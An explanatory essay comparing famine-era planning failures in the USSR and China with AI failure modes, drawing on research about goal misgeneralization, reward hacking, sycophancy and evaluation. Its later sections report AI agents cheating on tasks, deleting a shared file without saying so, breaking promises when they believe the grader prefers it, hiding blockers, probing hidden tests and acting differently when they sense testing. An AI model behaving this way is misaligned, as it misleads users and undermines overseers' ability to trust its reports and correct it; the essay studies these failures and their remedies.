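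The hunger is the same in both places, but an honest inspector could relieve it only under the misinformed government, which has suffered a model failure. If that government learns the true figure of 100 tonnes, it takes 30 percent, and the village keeps the 70 tonnes it needs. The exporting government has suffered a target failure, and the inspector could tell it nothing new.

Most governments care about villagers to some degree. Suppose a government counts each tonne it takes as a gain of 1 and each tonne missing from the villagers' food as a loss of *w*. If *w* is more than 1 and the government knows the harvest, it stops at 30 tonnes. If *w* is less than 1, it takes as much as it can carry, whatever it knows about the harvest. A government with a high *w* can still take too much if it overestimates the harvest. If it believes the village grew 200 tonnes, it thinks it can safely take 130,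 which is more than the village actually grew.

### Sorting the campaigns

We can apply the same test to the real campaigns by imagining that the leaders had kept their goals but known and believed the relevant facts.

| Policy | False belief behind it | Would the truth have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Vernalization | Chilled seed yields much more | Yes |
| Oaks sown in nests | Crowded seedlings do not compete | Yes |
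| Close planting and deep ploughing | Yield keeps rising with density and depth | Yes |
| Killing sparrows | The birds cost more grain than they save | Yes |
| Sowing less grain for 1959 | The 1958 harvest had roughly doubled | Yes |
| Chinese procurement and exports | Villages had grain to spare | Partly |
| Soviet procurement in Ukraine, 1932 | Peasants were hiding large stocks | Probably not |
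| Arrests of geneticists | Saboteurs were slowing plant breeding | Partly |

The sparrow campaign came close to being this test. Mao wanted more grain throughout, and he called off the killing a few months after he read a report on what the birds ate.

The amount of grain taken from Ukraine is harder to explain by ignorance. The state took more from provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests. Overestimating the harvest could have led it to take too much everywhere, but would not explain this difference.

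Ignorance explains Chinese procurement in 1958 better than in 1959, when the state took a record share although Mao knew that many of the reports were false. The death toll in 1961 suggests that accurate information still mattered. By the estimates Fan and colleagues use, more than ten million people died of hunger in 1960 and about two million in 1961, after Beijing had begun nationwide relief. Deaths fell even though villages kept less grain on average in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. Relief does not explain the whole decline, since many of the weakest people had already died, but Beijing acted once it accepted there was a famine.

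In An and colleagues' model of the Great Leap, the planner's impatience to industrialize and his false faith in collective farms reinforce each other. That faith had some apparent support, because farm output grew between 1953 and 1957, while peasants were joining cooperatives. The government raised investment from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959, and in 1958 it recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities.

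Suppose the invented village has 100 workers and harvests one tonne per worker. A planner who thinks collective farming doubles what each worker can grow might send 50 of them to a steelworks and still expect 100 tonnes, but he would get only 50. An equally impatient planner who knew the truth would send fewer, because the steelworkers also need food. But he might still send some and accept more hunger than a more patient planner would.

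Some officials behind the arrests may have believed the confessions about sabotage, and the truth might have changed their minds. But the state also wanted obedience, and it got that by removing people who contradicted it. The grain was lost because of false beliefs about plants, which lasted as long as they did partly because the leaders valued loyalty above finding out what was true.

### What the foresters left out

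In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of large planning schemes that failed, the political scientist James Scott described how a narrow goal can produce a false belief. For example, German states in the late eighteenth century wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters learned to calculate how much saleable wood a forest held. They then replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce or pine, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop did very well, but after two or three generations of pure spruce, yields had often fallen by 20 to 30 percent because clearing away undergrowth, dead wood and other species had damaged the soil.

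By the village test, this was a failure of the model, since a treasury that wanted timber would not knowingly have ruined the soil that grew it. But the foresters measured wood because the treasury wanted it, and paid much less attention to the rest of the forest. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the people who made the mistake died before anyone could see it.

Scott thought the worst schemes needed more than bad knowledge, and he listed four conditions for them: a state that simplifies nature and society in order to administer them, an exaggerated faith in scientific planning, a willingness to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Soviet collectivization met all four. He judged the collective farms a failure at growing food but a considerable success at letting the state take the food and control the farmers.

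### The argument from incompetence

Some AI researchers worry about powerful optimization, meaning a system so good at finding ways to reach its goal that even a small mistake in the goal could do enormous harm. There is a good case that the Soviet and Chinese disasters illustrate incompetence instead, though they look at first like powerful optimization because each country was driven towards one number.

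False beliefs about farming wasted a huge amount of effort. Peasants spent months burying fertile soil, and communes sowed grain they could have eaten. The policies also failed to achieve the state's own goals. Mao wanted a larger harvest and foreign currency for machinery, but the harvest shrank sharply, and in 1961 China had to spend foreign currency on grain. A capable optimizer would have noticed within a season that close planting did not work. It would also have kept its critics, as capable institutions do, because they find its mistakes. On this view, we can learn from the famine about rulers who shot or silenced their best advisers, but very little about a system that is good at getting what it wants.

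This argument is convincing about the agronomy, since nobody skilled at growing rice would plant it ten times as densely as usual. It is less convincing about grain deliveries, which did harm because officials were very good at taking grain out of villages. By Kasahara and Li's figures, the state collected 46 million tonnes in 1957, 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, the year the harvest fell. Exports more than doubled between 1957 and 1959, to pay for industrial equipment and repay Soviet loans.

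Even here incompetence made things worse. By Kasahara and Li's estimates, a more skilful government could have exported just as much and avoided a large part of the harm by sparing the hungriest counties, though it would also have needed a motive to do so.

Pressure to meet a target can also cause the incompetence. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now means that a measure stops being a good measure when people are rewarded for raising it.

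Suppose true yields differ between counties with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and honest reporting mistakes add another 3 percent. The correlation between reported and true yields is then 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96, and a minister can easily identify the best counties. Now suppose he promotes officials by their reports, and some exaggerate wildly while others hardly exaggerate at all. If the exaggeration has a standard deviation of 50 percent and is unrelated to the true yield, the correlation falls to 10/√(10² + 50²), or about 0.2. The minister has made his own figures nearly useless by basing promotions on them. Pressing harder for grain would make them worse, so his ignorance is a result of the pressure he applies.

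Capable institutions don't always keep their critics either. Fan and colleagues mention the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive fired two dissenting chief risk managers before it collapsed in September 2008. They also cite research on Wall Street employees who worked with mortgage securities. Most were surprisingly unaware of the housing bubble at its peak and were buying homes for themselves, which suggests that they believed what their firms were selling. A defender of the incompetence argument can reply that Lehman's collapse shows bad institutions get weeded out, but the bank was large and successful for a long time first, and its failure harmed many people outside it.

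A government with false harvest figures also has to change course eventually, when it finds the granaries empty, as Beijing did in 1961. The exporting government across the border never gets this surprise, because it expected to leave 40 tonnes. Better information might make it more careful with its workers, since hungry peasants work badly. But a government that cared only about grain would feed the people who could plough and would have no reason to feed the old and the sick. It could continue this policy for much longer than Mao continued the Great Leap.

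Any agent that needs accurate beliefs to reach its goal has a reason to protect the sources of those beliefs. Stalin needed a working atomic bomb, and physicists in the nuclear programme had more freedom than geneticists did. A planner who understood Goodhart's law would pay for independent crop surveys and stop promoting people for their reports. A very capable optimizer should therefore have fewer mistaken beliefs of the kind that ruined harvests.

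The answer covers only the facts that the goal depends on, though. The exporting government needs honest agronomists and accurate railway timetables, but it doesn't need to know how many villagers have died unless the deaths reduce the harvest. It can listen to a soil expert while jailing anyone who says the exports should stop. People in large organizations also have goals of their own. China needed true figures in 1959, but a county secretary could lose his career for supplying one.

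Scott's account of collectivization suggests that competence is not a single quantity. The Soviet state was bad at agronomy but very good at making people comply, and this combination was worse than being weak at both. If a government with the same beliefs about seed had no power over farmers, they could have ignored its bad advice.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

AI researchers drew a related distinction in 2022 while studying reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a numerical reward. In a new situation, the trained program may lose its capability, or it may remain skilful but pursue something its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

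Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent could still play the game, jumping over pits and dodging monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in random places in about 2 percent of the training levels made the problem much rarer.

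Rohin Shah and colleagues described more cases the same year in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept losing points.

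The designers rewarded the right thing in both experiments. The agent's behaviour looks like a target failure, since it ran competently towards the wrong place. But if the designers had put the agent to use, they would have made a model failure, because they would have believed they had trained a coin collector when nothing in the training levels distinguished one from an agent that runs to the right. A disaster with an AI system could therefore be either kind of failure, depending on whether one is describing the system or the people who released it.

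These were small agents in simple games. Evidence from 2026 concerns language models, which answer questions and carry out tasks on computers.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Both kinds of failure in the village are systematic: the same goal and the same beliefs produce the same harm every year. AI errors might instead be mostly noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts,

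error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

To illustrate the formula, suppose two inspectors report on a harvest of 100 tonnes. The first always reports 200, so his bias is 100, his variance is 0 and his error is 100², or 10,000. The second reports 0 or 200 with equal probability, so his bias is 0, but his variance is 10,000 and his error is therefore also 10,000. Averaging many reports would remove most of the second inspector's error but none of the first's.

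Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, while accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. They were less consistent on the hardest questions, though that result was noisier.

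In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that the larger models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

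That is a real reason to doubt that future AI failures will look like the Great Leap, in which officials across the country exaggerated in the same direction. But the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the tasks had clear right answers. Measuring bias also doesn't distinguish between the two failures in the village. A model that always gives a wrong answer would get the same score whether it does so because it believes the answer or because training rewarded it.

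Hägele and colleagues also think their tasks had little of the bias that arises when a training objective differs from what the designers wanted. They worry that where the objective is badly chosen, this bias will come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Their results therefore don't settle how dangerous a wrong target would be.

### Guessing

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. Models answer difficult factual questions without any search tools, after an instruction to answer only if confident. Another model grades the answers. The "hallucination rate" is

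*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 15, its rate is 30/50, or 60 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59 percent and its GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that 59 percent of Astra's answers were wrong. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got 6 wrong and declined 4 would also score 60 percent, with a fifth as many wrong answers as the model in the example above. The 2026 rates cannot be compared directly with those of 2025, when Jackson and colleagues found 81 percent for GPT-5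 and 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed easy questions and added new ones.

A wrong answer looks like a model failure. The missing fact certainly is one, but the guess is more ambiguous, because the model may wrongly think it knows the answer or training may have taught it to bluff. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right improves the expected score. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work that blames such scoring for persistent guessing. Their own index subtracts a point for each mistake. A guess that is right with probability *q* then earns *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1 points on average, so guessing improves the expected score only if *q* is above one half. The hallucination rate counts only the answers, so it can't be used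 to distinguish a confident mistake from a bluff.

### Cheating

Reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on a task without doing what the user wanted, is closer to what the exporting government did. To cheat an automatic scorer, an agent has to understand something about how the scorer works.

The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models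 means little, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be chance.

The rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and they measure what agents did without establishing why. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. If the agent knew the other team was using the file, it had the wrong target. If it never checked, it had a false picture of the store, though a more considerate agent would have checked.

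Cheating is also hard to detect. Researchers usually rely on people or other models to spot it, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one, and varies how much the instructions reveal about a shortcut to see whether this prevents cheating. Changing the instructions resembles sending the inspector to the village, except that it can change what an agent is trying to do as well as what it knows.

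Some AI agents clearly knew the rules they broke. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests by having a model read the agents' reasoning and actions. Its figures are minimum estimates because the model can miss cheats. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour, but an inspector who told these agents the rules would only have repeated what they had already written.

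Cheating therefore fits a wrong target better than a wrong picture of the world, at least when agents recognize a rule and break it. Guessing can come from either problem. Much of the error that Hägele and colleagues measured fits neither explanation, because it has no consistent direction. More capable models will probably get more facts right and make fewer unintentional mistakes. AISI warns that they could also find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

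Cheating rates measured in agents working alone may also be much too low for agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others. Chinese communes had competed in much the same way in the summer of 1958, each reporting a bigger harvest than the last. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, so that agents knew it had been rejected, most still copied it.

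## Agreeable advisers, human and artificial

A program can check whether an AI agent's code runs, but it can't easily check whether advice about a quarrel or a business plan is good. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer and train their AI models to give more answers like those. This training has made chatbots much more useful, but it can also reward a model for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The officials who reported miraculous harvests in 1958 also worked for people who liked good news and had trouble checking it.

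### How a small preference grows

Approval training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a grader picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer graders will pick. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

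*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73 percent. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score well, without letting it drift too far from where it started.

The usual form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how it can magnify a small bias in the graders. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

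Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 30 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Graders prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons. To match those choices, the reward model has to score agreement about 0.2 higher than correction, because the natural logarithm of 55/45 is about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2*β*). The last column of the table shows the result if graders instead prefer the correction 55 percent of the time.

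| Strength of training (*β*) | Model agrees, if graders slightly prefer agreement | Model agrees, if graders slightly prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

A grader might never notice a preference for agreement this slight, yet strong training amplifies it until the model nearly always agrees. A model that never agreed with the false belief would not change, because training multiplies the probability of agreement, which would stay at zero.

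Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also grades the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will take agreement for accuracy.

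### Early evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized, and some switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although each assistant could name the right one when asked directly.

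To find out whether graders had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a grader chose, though graders also favoured truthful answers. The reward model for Claude 2 usually scored a helpful correction above a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time.

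Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF improves answers or only makes them more convincing. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted wrong answers about the passages 24 points more often, and faulty programs 18 points more often.

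Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors, and its code became harder to read. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, but nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

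Graders may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. Later training includes imitating sample answers as well as pleasing graders. Sharma and colleagues had already found that Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began.

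### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Those users were mostly rating answers to their own questions, the situation that worries Shapira and colleagues.

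Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no formal test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update, so it released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted, since the company's own guidelines ruled out sycophancy.

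OpenAI let a measure of popularity outweigh expert judgement, much as Lysenko's supporters let questionnaires outweigh field trials. But its testers could voice doubts without risking arrest, and the company reversed its decision within four days and published an account of the mistake. It also promised to let such doubts block future releases, even when the measurements look good.

### Working for the grader

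A model that tries to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developer wants, because the two behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

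They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

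An early version of the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

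Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions again sided with the grader more often, while behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The run left out safety training, so these rates do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that good behaviour on a test can be fragile. The late copy that kept its promise 91 percent of the time would have looked honest to an inspector, but it broke the same promise most of the time once it believed the grader favoured something else.

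Released models have a less dramatic fault that may be related. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". But the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. That would explain the omissions, since a report that mentions no obstacle looks more like success, but this is his opinion and the omissions could have other causes.

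### What agreeable advice does to decisions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading AI models with people on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 percent of the online forum disputes in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

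They then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to a franker one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier draft, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, and offers this as a possible reason people were less willing to make amends.

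Agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Participants stated a guess and then saw more examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed, though 2-8-14 would have refuted the guess. Only 5.9 percent of people using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw examples picked without regard to their guesses.

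A user can apply the laws of probability correctly and still go wrong if someone has selected the examples. Suppose she considers the broad and the narrow rule equally likely, and an example such as 8-10-12 is ten times as likely to turn up by chance under the narrow one. Three such examples raise the odds in favour of the narrow rule, which is wrong, to 1,000 to 1. She would be right to be that confident if the examples were random, but the chatbot chose them to fit her guess.

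Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. About 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing cash with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. Of the arguments the chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the user's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive such people further apart.

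When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less but did not drive them apart, and users liked it slightly less. They attribute this to people expecting some flattery and discounting it, as the superior does in Prendergast's model of "yes men". People who rarely used AI were worse at discounting it.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a somewhat sycophantic adviser with none. Agreeable advice can be worse than frank advice and still be better than no advice, provided it contains some facts the user did not have. It would do more harm if people used it in place of franker advice. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and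 less satisfying* (2026) found a small shift in that direction. Users of a sycophantic AI had a weaker preference for taking their problems to friends and family than users of a neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

### Officials and models compared

A Chinese county secretary might win promotion by reporting a huge harvest, or lose his career by reporting hunger. Training an AI model on human approval selects for similar reports, even if the model wants nothing, because training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In both systems, if the people giving the rewards hope for good news and cannot check the facts, good news will become more common whether or not it is true.

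AI developers' greatest advantage is that they can check their models. Beijing had no independent way to check the harvest reports of 1958. Decades later, Fan and colleagues had to use grain shipments to infer what officials had known, and nobody can test what would have happened that summer if Mao had been more sceptical. Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, could give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs and watch what each one did. Researchers can also ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and change a single sentence to see whether flattery changes the result.

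Some advisers hide the truth, while others do not know it. China's provincial officials knew in 1959 about the hunger that their reports concealed, and Eichfeld and Luk'ianenko understood the genetics they disowned in 1948. The AI assistants that repeated a user's mistake about a poem resemble these officials and scientists, because they gave the right answer when nobody had suggested a wrong one. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, by contrast, may have had no better answer to give, and training only made their wrong answers more persuasive. Encouraging candour could help the assistants that repeated the mistake, but it would do little for a model that cannot solve the problem.

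Lysenko's rivals lost their laboratories and sometimes their lives, whereas someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another company's within seconds. But the second opinion is less independent than it seems. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, which were on average about as sycophantic as theirs. They found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

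Mistakes in a model are also easier to undo. A model is not under threat of arrest, and its developer can copy it, compare it with earlier versions and retrain it. OpenAI was able to restore the old GPT-4o because it had kept a copy, whereas Soviet geneticists could not recover the fly stocks that laboratories destroyed in 1948.

### One adviser for a billion people

Easy copying also spreads mistakes. If a thousand counties have a thousand different advisers, many of their errors will differ and some will cancel out. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all shared one default personality. By 2026 it had a billion weekly users. A change in the reward that makes the model slightly too agreeable now reaches all these users within days, and each one sees only a friendly answer to their own private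 question.

Hiring more graders does not necessarily reduce bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who grade under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree will not reveal it. Lysenko's questionnaires about vernalization had the same problem.

Graders may also be unable to judge difficult work. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which AI models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard deviations above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These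 models can solve hard problems whose answers a program can check, but a developer who used their grades of research plans to train the next model would be training it on something close to noise, or on whatever makes a plan sound good.

Such an adviser could do the most damage under a ruler who has already silenced everyone else. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made this argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In an autocracy, they write, a machine learning system depends on data that censorship and fear have already distorted, and its conclusions may then look like independent confirmation. They were responding to a common expectation that AI would help autocrats by supplying information their frightened subjects withheld. Democracies have biased data too, but elections and a free press can expose some of the errors.

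Satellite images of crops illustrate both sides of this dispute. An accurate estimate from such images could have shown Mao in 1958 that the harvest was about half what his officials claimed. But a program that estimates harvests from images has to be trained on fields with known yields. If it had been trained on the provinces' inflated figures, it would have estimated more than twice the grain that was there. Its estimates would have agreed closely with the official reports, and Mao might have taken this as proof that the reports were honest. Weighing the grain from a few hundred randomly chosen plots would have prevented this error, if the people who weighed it had felt safe reporting the results. AI could therefore help an autocrat who allows some independent measurement, but without such measurement it could deepen an autocrat's delusions.

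### Putting the checks back

Developers can replace some opinions with results, as a field trial does. They can run a program on hidden cases, compare a forecast with what happened, or ask questions whose answers experts have settled. Wen and colleagues' study shows why two easy tests are not enough. Results are also an imperfect reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on automatically checked tasks is the main reason models come to care about the grader. They mention an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Developers therefore need to keep some tests entirely out of training, just as a breeder needs trials run by someone other than the seed seller.

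In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders do more of this checking. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

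These evaluators are much better placed than China's statistical bureaus, which answered to local leaders. They somewhat resemble the 1965 commission at Gorki Leninskie, which published its tables along with Lysenko's reply. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks, though the evaluators lack bank examiners' legal powers and rely on the access that a company agreed to give them.

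A third remedy is to stop punishing reports of failure. Suppose an agent finds that a file it needs is missing. Its grader gives 1 point for finished work and 0 for an admission of failure, and catches 70 percent of attempts to hide a failure. Hiding a failure therefore scores 0.3 points on average, so training will favour it. Giving 0.4 points for an honest admission would reverse this, but it would also reward the agent for giving up on any task it had less than a 40 percent chance of completing. It works better to deduct a point each time the grader catches a concealment. Hiding a failure then scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points, on average, so an admission can still score zero.

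The deduction works only if graders catch most of the concealment. If the work is so difficult that they catch only 30 percent, hiding earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so it is rewarded again. The penalty Shapira and colleagues propose for agreeing with false claims likewise requires a reliable way to recognize such agreement. A model can also learn to be candid only in some situations. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, models recognized that they were being tested and sided with the user because they expected a grader to reward it.
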